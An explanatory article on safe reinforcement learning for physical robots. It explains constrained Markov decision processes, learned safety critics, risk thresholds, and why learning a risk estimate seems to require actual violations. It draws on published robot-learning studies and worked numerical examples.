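# Learning to avoid damage without causing it: the bootstrapping problem in safe reinforcement learning on physical robots

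## Why is trial and error different on a physical robot?

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a skill by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. Most research on the method takes place in computer simulation, where an error wastes some computing time. On a physical robot, an error can damage real objects. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, the carton may break and spill the milk. Somebody then has to clean up and put a new carton in place before the robot can continue learning.

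To recognise a tipping motion before making it, the robot needs an estimate of how likely each motion is to cause a spill. It would usually form this estimate by fitting it to examples. Some of those examples have to be spills, because careful handling alone gives little indication of where the danger begins. The bootstrapping problem is that the robot needs spills to form the estimate it would use to avoid them. Thananjeyan and colleagues treat this as a practical difficulty, since a robot that learns about its constraints by exploring violates them a significant number of times. Whether it has to violate them is a harder question, and the answer depends on what the robot knows before it starts.

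### The basic vocabulary

At each moment the robot is in a *state*, which for the milk task would include the angles of its joints and the positions of the carton and whatever stands next to it. The robot chooses an *action*, typically a motor command that lasts a fraction of a second, and the world moves to a new state. The robot does not know in advance how the world will respond, and chance may play a part. For example, a wet carton may slip on one attempt and not on the next. After each step the robot receives a *reward*, a number the designer has assigned to progress on the task. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The aim of learning is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where later rewards usually count for somewhat less than early ones. This setup is called a Markov decision process.

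A robot that always takes the action it currently rates best never finds out what the others do. It therefore needs *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. At the beginning, it often picks these actions at random. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) present a small four-legged robot that learns to walk directly on hardware. One of their learning programs defaulted to 5,000 random steps before any learning began. They cut this to 2,000, or about four minutes of random movement, partly because random actions could damage the robot.

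*Online* reinforcement learning improves the policy using rewards the robot receives as it acts. *Offline* learning uses a fixed record that a person or another policy produced earlier. The robot does not move during offline learning, so nothing breaks, but the learner cannot find out what would have followed an action missing from the record. The two are easy to combine. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) first trains a robot arm offline on human demonstrations and then lets it improve online.

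In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" also has a technical sense, which is updating one estimate from another. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. Its robot plays Atari games by pushing a real joystick. To judge how good an action was, the program adds up the rewards from the next twelve frames and, instead of waiting for the game to end, adds its current estimate of the rewards that will follow. This computational shortcut is separate from the problem discussed here, because a learner that waited for the end of every attempt would still need spilled milk to learn about spilling.

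### Writing the limit down

Reward alone is a poor way of expressing "do not spill". A designer can subtract points for every spill, but then a large enough gain in speed will pay for one. The *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two matters apart. Each step carries a cost c as well as a reward r, and the task is to find the policy that

maximises E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

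Here E is the expected value, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, γ is the discount on later steps, and d is the safety budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses this general form. Thananjeyan and colleagues use a special case in which the cost is 1 in a state that violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. An episode (one attempt, from the starting position to the next reset) ends at the first violation, so the sum never exceeds 1. Without a discount, its expected value is the probability that the episode contains a violation, and d is an upper limit on that probability. A discount loosens this limit because later violations count for less. At γ = 0.9, a spill ten steps ahead counts as 0.35 of a spill.

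Even a limit that the robot respects permits some damage. Li and colleagues trained their real arm for 50 episodes on each task. If the permitted probability of a spill is 0.1 per episode, a robot can stay within the limit in all 50 and still be expected to spill five times. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), distinguishes constraints that hold at all times, those that hold with a stated probability, and those that a method merely encourages the robot to respect. It places the constrained Markov decision process, which limits an expected total, in the last and weakest group.

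### Safe at the end, or safe on the way

The formula above constrains only the final policy. A robot that learns online runs through a series of policies, and each of them moves the actual machine. *Training-time safety* requires every policy in the series to meet the limit, while safety after training requires this only of the last one. Wendl and colleagues apply the budget d to every episode, because they consider poor performance tolerable while the robot learns but a lapse in safety intolerable. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method that reduces falls during training without changing what the finished policy can do, though so far only in simulation.

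On a physical robot, it is not enough for a method to converge to a safe policy, because the robot can commit many violations during training. A common family of methods penalizes violations and adjusts the weight of the penalty as training proceeds. While measured violations exceed the allowed limit, the weight rises and the policy becomes more careful. These methods therefore rely on the violations they are meant to prevent, and a proof of convergence covers only the policy that training converges to. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a violation in episode n is 1/√n. This chance approaches zero and is down to 1% by episode 10,000, but by then the robot would be expected to have had about 200 violations.

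The numbers in actual experiments can be higher. Li and colleagues let simulated arms practise pushing and kicking objects for a million steps per task. Although the arms started with a policy trained on demonstrations and used a method designed to avoid failures, the average number of episodes with a failure that would have required human help ranged from about 880 to about 3,390 across the four tasks. With a real arm and a fragile object such as a vase, a breakage would have ended the experiment early.

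### What a failure costs on hardware

A simulator can return to any stored state at once. The physical world offers nothing comparable, and most of the differences follow from this.

The Open Ant is a favourable case for trial and error. It weighs 1.2 kilograms, its designers gave it oversized motors so that it would survive random movements, and it can keep walking after it has rolled onto its back. It learned to walk in about an hour with two quite different learning algorithms. Even so, a leg broke during one of the learning runs (a missing screw may have contributed), and Lupu and colleagues needed up to ten minutes to repair it. The robot sometimes caught its legs in its own cables, and the experimenter had to pause the run, free it and carry it back to the start. The team had also considered a walking humanoid, which would have needed interventions that are trivial in simulation but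 burdensome in a laboratory. Walking also ground a fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed the friction under the feet, and the feet wore through until the team fitted them with plastic socks. A cost that is either 0 or 1 represents such wear poorly, because no single step makes the hole in the foot.

Less visibly, trial and error on a physical robot also uses up time and human attention. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) measured both for a low-cost arm that moves a cube from a table to a tray and back, so that each task resets the other. In a first ten-minute session, a success took between 18 and 40 seconds, while a failed attempt could take the full 48 seconds allowed. A later experiment compared two rules for what to do next, over 51 minutes of robot time in total. Failures took 27% of the execution time when the arm attempted whichever task was feasible, and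 36% when it called for help after two failures in a row. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the extra human time under the second rule was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach. Both policies were frozen, meaning that the arm repeated what it already knew. A robot that also explores would presumably fail more often.

Each attempt on a physical robot takes time and effort, so training includes few of them. The physical arm used by Li and colleagues chose about five actions per second. At that rate, the million steps of their simulated training would take about 56 hours of continuous movement, not counting resets. Their training on hardware consisted of 50 episodes per task. Such a short run also gives poor evidence about rare dangers. A violation with a 2% chance per episode has more than a one-in-three chance of never occurring in 50 episodes, which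 may lead the robot's designers to conclude wrongly that there is no danger.

Finally, some outcomes cannot be undone, at least not by the robot. Li and colleagues single out failures that require a person to step in, such as spilled water, broken glass or an object pushed out of reach. Methods that teach the robot to reset the scene itself are of little use here. Such a failure need not involve damage. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) describes a robot that learns to balance a puck on a platform. The puck cannot fall off, but without a reset routine it can get stuck in a corner, after which the data hardly vary and the robot can learn almost nothing from them.

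Good engineering can remove some of these problems. In early versions of the Atari robot, the plastic gears wore out, and then the joystick did. Javed and colleagues switched to metal gears, smoothed the movements and added an automatic cut-off, after which their robots learned six games in nearly 145 hours of experiments without human intervention. The bootstrapping problem does not arise when none of the robot's possible actions can cause damage. However, this robot only touches a joystick. For a humanoid that can fall over, *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) gives the human assistant's work to a second robot, which protects the learner, detects its failures and resets it. The present set-up cannot carry the weight of a full-scale humanoid.

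### What a robot can know beforehand

Brunke and colleagues stress that guaranteeing safety inevitably depends on the amount of prior knowledge, and Wendl and colleagues say such knowledge lets a learner anticipate danger without harmful trial and error. Knowledge about constraints can come from recordings of earlier behaviour in which some constraints were violated, by accident or on purpose. It can also come from a model, either equations or a simulator, that predicts where an action will lead, ideally with a known margin of error. A written rule can set a limit in advance; for example, a cut-off in the Atari robot halts a motor if its current exceeds 1,200 milliamperes. Another source is a safe policy, a way of acting that already respects the constraints, however badly it does the job. Wendl and colleagues gave a real remote-controlled race car a cautious policy from a simulator before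 it began to learn on the track. Finally, a human supervisor can watch the robot and warn it or stop it.

All of this knowledge came from earlier experience. Javed and colleagues wrote their cut-off rule after finding that a current surge could leave a motor in a state that only a manual reboot would end.

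## What is a learned risk measure?

The motor cut-off in the Atari robot can detect danger from a single sensor reading, the current. Whether a gripper is about to tip a milk carton depends on the grip, the speed of the arm, the position of the carton and what the robot does next, so no single reading is enough to predict it. A learned risk measure combines these factors into one number, which the control program can check before the robot moves.

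A learned risk measure is usually a *safety critic*. In reinforcement learning, a critic is a function that estimates how well an action will turn out, and a safety critic estimates how likely the action is to end badly. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained one in simulation for their method, SQRL. Thananjeyan and colleagues also built Recovery RL on a safety critic. In both methods, the critic is a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1.

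### The definition

The constrained Markov decision process adds up discounted costs from the start of an episode. The safety critic uses the same sum, but the sum can begin in any state s and with any action a:

Q(s, a) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ].

The cost c₀ is for the current state, c₁ is for the next, and so on. Each cost is again 1 in a violating state and 0 in any other. The robot first takes action a, whether or not its policy would have chosen it, and then follows the policy. The discount γ is separate from the discount on rewards.

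The sum has a recursive form, which relates the risk now to the risk one step later:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. In a violating state, c is 1, so the second term is 0 and the value is 1. In any other state, c is 0, and the value is γ times the expected value at the next step.

The factor (1 − c) means that an episode ends at its first violation, so at most one cost in the sum is nonzero. Without this factor, a robot that stayed pressed against an obstacle would add a cost at every step, and with γ = 0.9 the total could approach 10. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, write the same quantity as the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation.

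Like the expected cost of an episode, Q equals the probability of a violation only if γ is 1. If γ is smaller, Q depends on both how likely a violation is and how soon it would come. At γ = 0.9, a value of 0.81 can mean a certain violation in two steps or a 90% chance of one at the next step.

### A walk towards an edge

Suppose a robot stands on a line of positions that leads to an edge, and reaching the edge counts as a fall. Its policy is to always walk one position towards the edge. The value at the edge is 1. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 one step away, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 two steps away, and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 three steps away. A risk threshold of 0.75 therefore flags the positions one and two steps from the edge, but allows the robot to keep walking from three steps away.

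Now give the robot a policy that walks up to the last position before the edge, turns round and stays away. The ground is the same, but the values change:

| Distance from the edge | Risk of a forward step, if the robot then always walks on | Risk of a forward step, if the robot then turns back in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 steps | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 0.729 | 0 |

The last forward step is equally risky under both policies, because it takes the robot straight over the edge before either policy can correct it. Two steps from the edge, the risk of moving forward depends entirely on what the robot does afterwards. Risk therefore depends on the place, the action and the policy. A critic fitted to the reckless policy would stop a careful robot one position too early. Using a critic fitted to the careful policy on a reckless robot is more dangerous, because its value of 0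 at two steps is correct only if the robot then turns round.

The example also shows why the critic takes the action as an input. Under the first policy, a forward step from two positions away has a risk of 0.81, but a step back has a risk of 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66, which is below the threshold. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that a critic of states alone would be simpler. However, it could trigger a correction only after the robot had reached an unsafe state.

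The risk takes values in between when the outcome depends on chance. If the careful robot slips and goes over the edge in one out of ten turns, and otherwise stays safe from then on, the risk of turning at the last position is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

### Training the critic

On the line, the next position is known in advance. A real robot has no table of the probabilities of each next state, so training replaces the expected value with samples. Every step of the robot produces a record of the state, the action, the next state and the cost. For each record, the training program draws an action a′ that the policy might take in the next state and computes a target,

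y = c + (1 − c) · γ · Q̄(s′, a′).

It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. Q̄ is a second copy of the network that follows the first slowly, so the target does not jump with every adjustment.

If all values on the line start at 0, the first pass through the records raises only the value at the edge, to 1. The second pass raises the position before it to 0.9, the third raises the one before that to 0.81, and so on. This is bootstrapping in the computational sense, and it needs at least one record of a fall to begin. Srinivasan and colleagues use this to explain why the critic can't be an ordinary classifier trained on single moments, which can recognise a robot that has fallen over but not one that is going to fall.

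Errors in the network can make a dangerous action look safe. As a precaution, Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher of the two estimates. Shithil and Liu (2026) do the same in *SEVI*, where a robot arm learns to plug a USB connector into a motherboard.

Training a risk measure also requires cost labels. In a simulated task where a gripper pulls one block from among others, Thananjeyan and colleagues could get these labels from the simulator, which recorded a violation when any object tilted by 15 degrees or more. For their physical experiment, on a surgical robot, they had to train another neural network to detect collisions from the robot's readings and joint positions. Shithil and Liu list force limits, keep-out regions and human annotation as sources of labels on hardware. Errors in the labels directly cause errors in the risk estimate.

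Shithil and Liu tested a critic trained in the manner of SQRL on recorded attempts at the USB task by a real robot arm. It detected 58% of the unsafe attempts and correctly passed 81% of the safe ones. After they added distracting objects and laid the cables differently, the figures fell to 51% and 65%, not far above guessing. Their own critic also estimates how much evidence supports each prediction, and their system treats a poorly supported prediction as a warning. This system detected 82% of the unsafe attempts under familiar conditions and 57% under changed ones. Either critic took less than 3 milliseconds per check, which is fast enough for an arm that chose ten actions per second.

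### Three ways to use the estimate

The most direct way to use a learned risk measure is to reject risky actions. In SQRL, the policy proposes several actions, the program discards those whose risk is above a threshold, and the robot takes one of the rest, favoring those the policy rated more likely. If all of them are above the threshold, the robot takes the one with the lowest risk. In Srinivasan and colleagues' simulations, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much reward for the rest of the episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a filter that instead changes a proposed action as little as possible to make it safe.

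Alternatively, the program can hand over control to a recovery policy, as in Recovery RL. The critic's output then determines only when to intervene, and the recovery policy has to choose actions that move the robot away from danger.

The estimate, Q, can also enter the learning objective as a penalty. The learning program adds λ · (Q − ε) to the quantity it minimises, where ε is the threshold and λ is the adjustable weight of the penalty. This changes which actions the policy will propose later but does not stop the current one. The starting value of λ also matters a great deal. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned it separately for each task and arrived at values from 10 to 5,000. On hardware, trying each value could cause another series of violations. A designer can also combine a penalty with a filter, as SQRL does when it learns a new task.

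Shithil and Liu compared penalising violations with handing over control on the real USB task, running three three-hour sessions for each method. An unprotected standard learner averaged 56 unsafe events per session. A method that penalised violations averaged 37, and one that handed over control on the advice of an SQRL-style critic averaged 35. With standard deviations of 6 and 3, three sessions are too few to tell the last two apart. The gap was clearer in the two simulated tasks, where the penalty method had 281 and 410 events and the handover method had 220 and 358. On the real arm, the system that also handed over when there was little evidence had 15 events, compared with 32 for the same critic without this trigger. Much of the benefit on hardware therefore came from recognising where the risk estimate was unreliable.

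### What γ and the threshold control

The discount γ determines how far ahead of a violation the warning begins, and the threshold ε determines how large a warning the robot will ignore, but neither means much without the other. If a violation is certain in n steps, its value is γⁿ, and the threshold flags it if γⁿ > ε. If the only danger is a violation at the next step, with probability p, the value is γp. The table below applies both formulas to the line and to settings from published experiments.

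| Setting | γ | Threshold | A certain violation triggers a warning from | A danger at the next step triggers a warning above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line of positions | 0.9 | 0.75 | 2 steps away | 83% |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, default (simulation) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps away | 14% |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, maze (simulation) | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps away | 30% |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, physical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps away | 9% |
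| Yang and colleagues (simulation) | 0.97 | 0.1 | 75 steps away | 10% |

The threshold of 0.75 makes the arithmetic on the line easy, but it is too high for a real robot with γ = 0.9, because it would permit a step with an 80% chance of a fall. The warning also has to come early enough for the robot to react. An arm that needs six steps to brake cannot stop in time if the warning begins two steps before the collision.

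An episode can be dangerous even when the risk threshold is low. Suppose a policy has a 4% risk of collision at every step, and the discount and threshold are those given for the physical robot in the table. Since the risk is the same in every state, the recursive equation gives γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)), or about 0.047. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the filter would never intervene, yet the robot would have a 64% probability of colliding within 25 steps. The threshold limits the discounted risk, and a strong discount gives little weight to the small risks that accumulate over later steps.

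Raising γ reveals that accumulation, but it also makes safe and unsafe positions harder to tell apart. On the line with γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.75 flags 28 positions instead of two. The values of the nearest three are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, so a small error in the network can reverse their order. Thananjeyan and colleagues observed the effect in plots of the critic for simulated navigation tasks. As they raised γ, the risk increased more gradually towards the obstacles, which gave earlier warning. At the highest setting, it had spread so widely that safe and unsafe states were hard to distinguish.

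At γ = 1, risk can spread to every state. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that the probability of having stayed safe can never rise with time. A robot with a 0.1% risk at every step will almost certainly violate the constraint if it runs for long enough, so an undiscounted critic without a time limit would give every state a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, the same robot has a value of about 0.009. A critic with a fixed horizon doesn't need a discount. The one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* predicts whether the robot will stay safe for a set number of steps.

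In practice, the threshold has to be above zero. Yang and colleagues explain that the training targets are never negative, so approximation errors leave the network's output slightly positive almost everywhere, and a threshold of zero would reject nearly every action. They used 0.1, and tested 0.05 and 0.2 in eight simulated tasks. As the threshold rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the average reward rose by about a tenth, while violations rose from almost none to 1% of the level of a standard learner. Individual tasks did not always follow the average, and in three of the eight the middle setting produced the most violations.

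The choice of threshold can change the robot's whole route. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated an agent that could reach its goal by a narrow path between two lava pits or by a long detour. At a threshold of 0.05 it took the detour, and at 0.2 it went between the pits, where random disturbances could push it in. They chose both γ and the threshold during practice in a setting where failures were tolerable, because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe. Shithil and Liu set their thresholds before online learning, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task, so their system needed failures to set the thresholds as well as to train the critic.

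### Other measures of risk

*Expected cumulative cost* is the expected sum of costs in the constrained Markov decision process when the episode continues after a violation. It therefore measures the expected amount of violation, while the critic estimates the probability that any violation occurs. Suppose one robot brushes an obstacle for a single step in every episode, and another stays pressed against it for ten steps in one episode out of ten. With a cost of 1 per step of contact and no discount, both have an expected cost of 1, but their probabilities of a violation are 1 and 0.1. Estimating the cost requires records that continue after the first violation, which a robot cannot supply after damage such as smashing a vase.

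A limit on cumulative cost can still limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state in an episode of T + 1 states and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one. Without discounting, the total cost equals the number of unsafe states minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, so the probability of reaching any unsafe state is also at most δ. Discounting weakens this limit, but the effect vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The condition is stricter than necessary, since a policy with rare but long violations can fail it and still keep the probability below δ.

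*Conditional value at risk* is the mean of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. It is most useful when damage varies in severity. If 96 attempts out of 100 cause no damage, three cost 1 euro each and one costs 20 euros, the average damage is 0.23 euros, but the average over the worst five attempts is 4.60 euros. If the only outcomes are "violation" and "no violation", the measure adds little, because it equals the violation probability divided by 5%, up to a maximum of 1. Estimating it also takes more data than estimating an average, because it depends on rare outcomes. In a run of 50 attempts on hardware, only two or three fall in the worst 5%. Srinivasan and colleagues object that methods which minimise this measure offer no way to assess the policies the robot tries while it is learning.

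*Reachability* and *feasibility* functions come from control theory. The classical version computes the states from which the robot can avoid the danger indefinitely. On the line, a robot that can stop at once is safe everywhere short of the edge, however badly its current policy behaves. If it slides one more step after braking, it can no longer avoid going over once it is moving forwards at the last position. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish several quantities with similar names. The reachability value is the worst violation on the path ahead, and it assumes a deterministic world. For a stochastic world, they use the undiscounted probability that a given policy will violate the constraint, which they call *optimal* when the policy is the safest possible. Yang and colleagues use "feasible region" for the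 states from which one particular policy never reaches a violation, so their measure is closely related to the safety critic.

The classical calculation uses a model of how the robot moves and an exact description of the forbidden states, so it needs no recorded accidents. It solves an equation on a grid that covers every possible state. For an arm with seven joints, even ten grid values for each joint's position and velocity would give 10¹⁴ points. Learned versions, such as the one Ganai and colleagues tested in simulation, replace the model and the grid with sampled experience. They can handle larger problems, but they again depend on samples in which something went wrong.

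## Why does learning the risk seem to require violations?

A safety critic learns about danger from the cost labels in its records. If the records contain no violation, every label is 0, and the training target shrinks to

y = γ · Q̄(s′, a′).

A network that outputs 0 for every state and action satisfies this equation, so its error is zero on every record and further training on the same records will not change it. Training also leads to this solution from other starting points. If an untrained network outputs 0.5 everywhere and γ is 0.7, the first round of fitting lowers the output to 0.35, the second to 0.245, and the tenth to 0.014, which is well below the thresholds in the experiments described so far.

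The value 0 may even be correct for the recorded behaviour, as it is for the robot on the line of positions that always turns back before the edge. Its records do not include the forward step from the last position, but the network still outputs a number for that step. Because it has learned to output 0 for everything nearby, it will probably output something close to 0 there too. The filter would then let the robot walk over the edge.

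Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, argue that this weakness applies to safety critics in general, including those of SQRL and Recovery RL. The costs used to train these critics register a violation only after it happens, so the methods learn what is safe only "through seeing unsafe trajectories". Luo and Ma conclude that such methods cannot achieve zero violations during training. In their simulations, the methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories on a simple pendulum task with a two-dimensional state.

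The figure of 80 is a result from particular programs, not a minimum, because a single fall is enough to give the critic a target above 0. That criticism also depends on what counts as training. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that their critic must visit unsafe states, but they confine those visits to a practice phase, so learning the real task could in principle involve no violations. Luo and Ma's method had no violations in simulated tasks with two to four state dimensions, but it started with a safe policy and a description of the unsafe states, so the designer had already supplied by hand some of what a critic learns from accidents.

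### Two worlds with the same history

A more general argument applies to every learning method. Imagine two worlds that differ only in what happens when the robot tilts a particular milk carton by 20 degrees. The tilt is harmless in one world because the carton is sealed, but spills milk in the other because the cap is loose. The robot has never tilted the carton, and its sensors cannot detect whether the cap is loose.

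Until the first tilt, the robot makes the same observations with the same probabilities in both worlds, so it chooses its actions with the same probabilities too. If it has a 30% chance of ever tilting the sealed carton, it has a 30% chance of tilting the loose one and spilling the milk. It can rule out the spill only by never tilting the carton in either world, which means giving up whatever it would have gained by tilting the sealed one. A larger network or a faster computer would not help, because the robot has no information about which world it is in. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe the same difficulty for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, where any untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster".

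The argument shows only that a robot that tries the tilt cannot be guaranteed to avoid a spill. It does not prove that a robot must cause damage in order to learn. If the carton is sealed, the robot can tilt it and learn something without spilling anything.

The same reasoning applies to getting out of trouble. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give an example of a robot deciding whether to move to a new place. The robot is certain that one of two routes would lead back, but it considers each equally likely to be the right one. They count the move as unsafe because the robot does not know which route to take.

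The number of violations depends heavily on how many new actions the task requires. Suppose a task offers 20 untried actions, and each is harmful with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A robot that tries them all will cause 20 × 0.1 = 2 violations on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A robot that tries only five has a 41% chance of at least one violation. If the task requires only one harmless action, the robot can stop as soon as it finds one, and the expected number of violations drops to about 0.11.

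### What a clean record proves

In these examples, one trial is enough to tell whether an action is harmful. On a physical robot, the outcome often depends on chance, so a single success is only weak evidence that the action is safe. If each episode has probability p of containing a violation, the probability that n independent episodes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Observing n episodes without a violation therefore gives 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 3/n.

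This upper limit is 1% after 300 clean episodes and 6% after 50, the number Li and colleagues ran on hardware for each task. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes, or 50 hours of operation if each lasts a minute.

The calculation also assumes that every episode uses the same policy in the same surroundings. During online learning, however, 300 episodes without a violation may come from 300 slightly different policies, so they do not strictly bound the violation rate of the next policy, which may well be the first to try something new.

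To estimate the rate itself, the robot needs actual violations. If the probability of a violation in each episode is p, the expected number in n episodes is np. When violations are rare, the standard deviation of this number is about √(np), so the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 25% therefore requires an expected 16 violations, and an error of 10% requires 100. Reaching 25% takes about 1,600 episodes at a rate of 1% and about 16,000 at 0.1%, so a safer robot needs more episodes but the same expected number of violations.

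### How many violations are enough?

Finding out whether an action can do harm at all requires much less evidence than measuring how often it does. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove several results about this easier problem in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. Their learner has no model of its surroundings, so they accept that unsafe events during training are unavoidable. They ask how many times the learner must try unsafe actions before it has identified them all.

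In the simplest version, there is only one state and a fixed set of actions. Each action a causes damage with an unknown probability μₐ, and the learner may keep only actions with μₐ = 0. It chooses among the remaining actions and permanently drops any action that causes damage, so it never drops a harmless one. It drops an unsafe action after 1/μₐ trials of that action on average. The expected number of trials of unsafe actions, which Castellano and colleagues call the *exposure*, is therefore at most the sum of 1/μₐ over all unsafe actions.

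Suppose a learner has 20 actions, two of which each cause damage in 5% of trials, and it drops an action once that action causes damage. On average, it will try the two unsafe actions at most 20 + 20 = 40 times, and no more than two of those trials will cause damage. If it picks at random among the remaining actions, it needs an average of 580 trials in total to find both unsafe ones. Even then, it can't tell that it has found them all, because it doesn't know how many there are, and n trials of an action without damage show only that the action's damage rate is probably below about 3/n.

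The exposure bound gives a sufficient number of trials, while the two-worlds argument gives a minimum number of violations. Suppose a harmful action causes harm every time it is tried, and trying one action teaches the robot nothing about the others. To find every harmless action, the robot must then try every action, so it commits at least as many violations as there are harmful actions. The method of Castellano and colleagues causes exactly that many.

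Tolerating some damage makes the learner cause more of it. Under the strict rule, which allows no damage, the learner can drop an action after one accident. If the designer instead accepts any action that does damage in up to 10% of trials, the learner has to collect enough trials to tell an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one. Castellano and colleagues do this with a sequential test, which compares the two possibilities after every trial and stops when the evidence is strong enough. If the test must keep at least 95% of the actions whose damage rate is 5% or lower, then by their bound it takes up to about 150 trials to detect an action with a rate just above 10%, and about 15 of those trials end in damage.

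Castellano and colleagues extend the strict rule to tasks with many states, where an action may lead to damage only several steps later. Their learner keeps a table of all state-action pairs. It marks a pair as unsafe if the pair causes damage or leads to a state in which every action is already marked. The expected number of trials needed to mark all unsafe pairs is finite, and its upper bound grows in proportion to the number of pairs and to the longest delay before damage can appear. The bound also grows as the possible transitions become less likely. The learner stops using marked pairs, so damage occurs at most once for each pair that causes it directly, and the learner can mark the earlier steps that lead to those pairs without another accident.

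A finite bound on the number of trials can still be too large for a physical robot. Castellano and colleagues simulated a robot moving around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. They divided its positions, headings and steering commands into 28,224 state-action pairs. Even if every outcome were certain and immediate, the bound would allow roughly 300,000 trials, or almost 17 hours at five actions per second. The proof also lets the learner start each trial from any pair it chooses, whereas a physical robot that has entered a state with no safe way out cannot jump to another state before it collides.

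In the simulation, the learner practised for two million episodes, each of which ended at a collision or after 100 steps. An agent given the resulting table then learned to drive to a goal, which it reached in all 100 test runs. A standard learner reached the goal in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes, and in 49 again after 50,000. Knowing the danger made the later task easier, but filling the table had already required collisions.

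### The five premises

The argument that a robot cannot learn a task without risking violations has five premises:

- The robot has no earlier data about the actions in question.
- A violation is the only signal of danger.
- Violations do harm where they occur.
- Nothing about an untried action follows from the actions already tried.
- The task needs untried actions.

The conclusion can fail if any of these is false. The table shows which premise each kind of prior knowledge denies.

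| Prior knowledge | Premise it denies | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded violations | The robot has no earlier data | The violations still happened, and the new task may involve other dangers |
| Practice in a simulator, at low speed or with padding | Violations do harm where they occur | The danger may differ on the real task |
| Warnings from a human supervisor | A violation is the only signal of danger | The person has to notice the danger in time |
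| Constraints written down in advance | A violation is the only signal of danger | The robot must work out which actions lead to a forbidden state |
| A model with a known margin of error | Nothing follows about untried actions | The margin may be wrong far from the data |
| A safe policy | The task needs untried actions | This holds only if the policy already does the task well enough |

A safe policy that performs the task poorly gives the robot a safe place to start, but the robot can improve only by taking actions that the policy would not have taken. Judging beforehand whether those actions are safe usually requires another kind of knowledge, so a safe policy does not by itself refute the argument.

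### What can the robot infer before it acts?

The result of one action on a physical object usually provides information about actions the robot hasn't tried. A table that stores each action separately leaves this information out. Suppose a robot arm can drop a plastic cup from any of 100 heights, and the cup breaks if it falls from above some unknown height. If the arm treats each height separately, it has to test them all and may break nearly 100 cups. If it knows that a cup that survives one height will survive every lower one, it can start at the bottom and find the limit by breaking only one cup, though this may take 100 drops. Allowing more breakages reduces the number of drops. If the arm may break two cups, 14 drops are enough. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, seven are enough, but each could break a cup.

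To find the exact limit without breaking any cups, the arm must measure something besides whether the cup broke. It could measure the force of each impact, for example, and stop before the force reaches the strength of the plastic. *Safe exploration* methods in the research literature often depend on such a measurement. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts with a set of points known to be safe and cautiously extends it. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a quantity at a new point from measurements at nearby points, with a margin of error. The method needs both a signal other than the violation label and a known relation between neighbouring places. If a rover measures a slope of 10 degrees, and the slope is known to change by at most 2 degrees per metre, the ground five metres ahead cannot be steeper than 20 degrees.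 A record containing only the label "no violation" would not support this inference, because the label stays at 0 until the rover crosses the limit.

Moldovan and Abbeel argued for inference in 2012. Most exploration methods at the time assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that the robot could get from any state to any other, which would make every mistake reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They call a policy δ-safe if a robot following it could be stopped at a random time and still return to its starting point with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance and the robot's uncertainty about the world. They also say that safe exploration usually requires the robot's beliefs about different places to be correlated, so that it can observe one place and learn something about another before going there.

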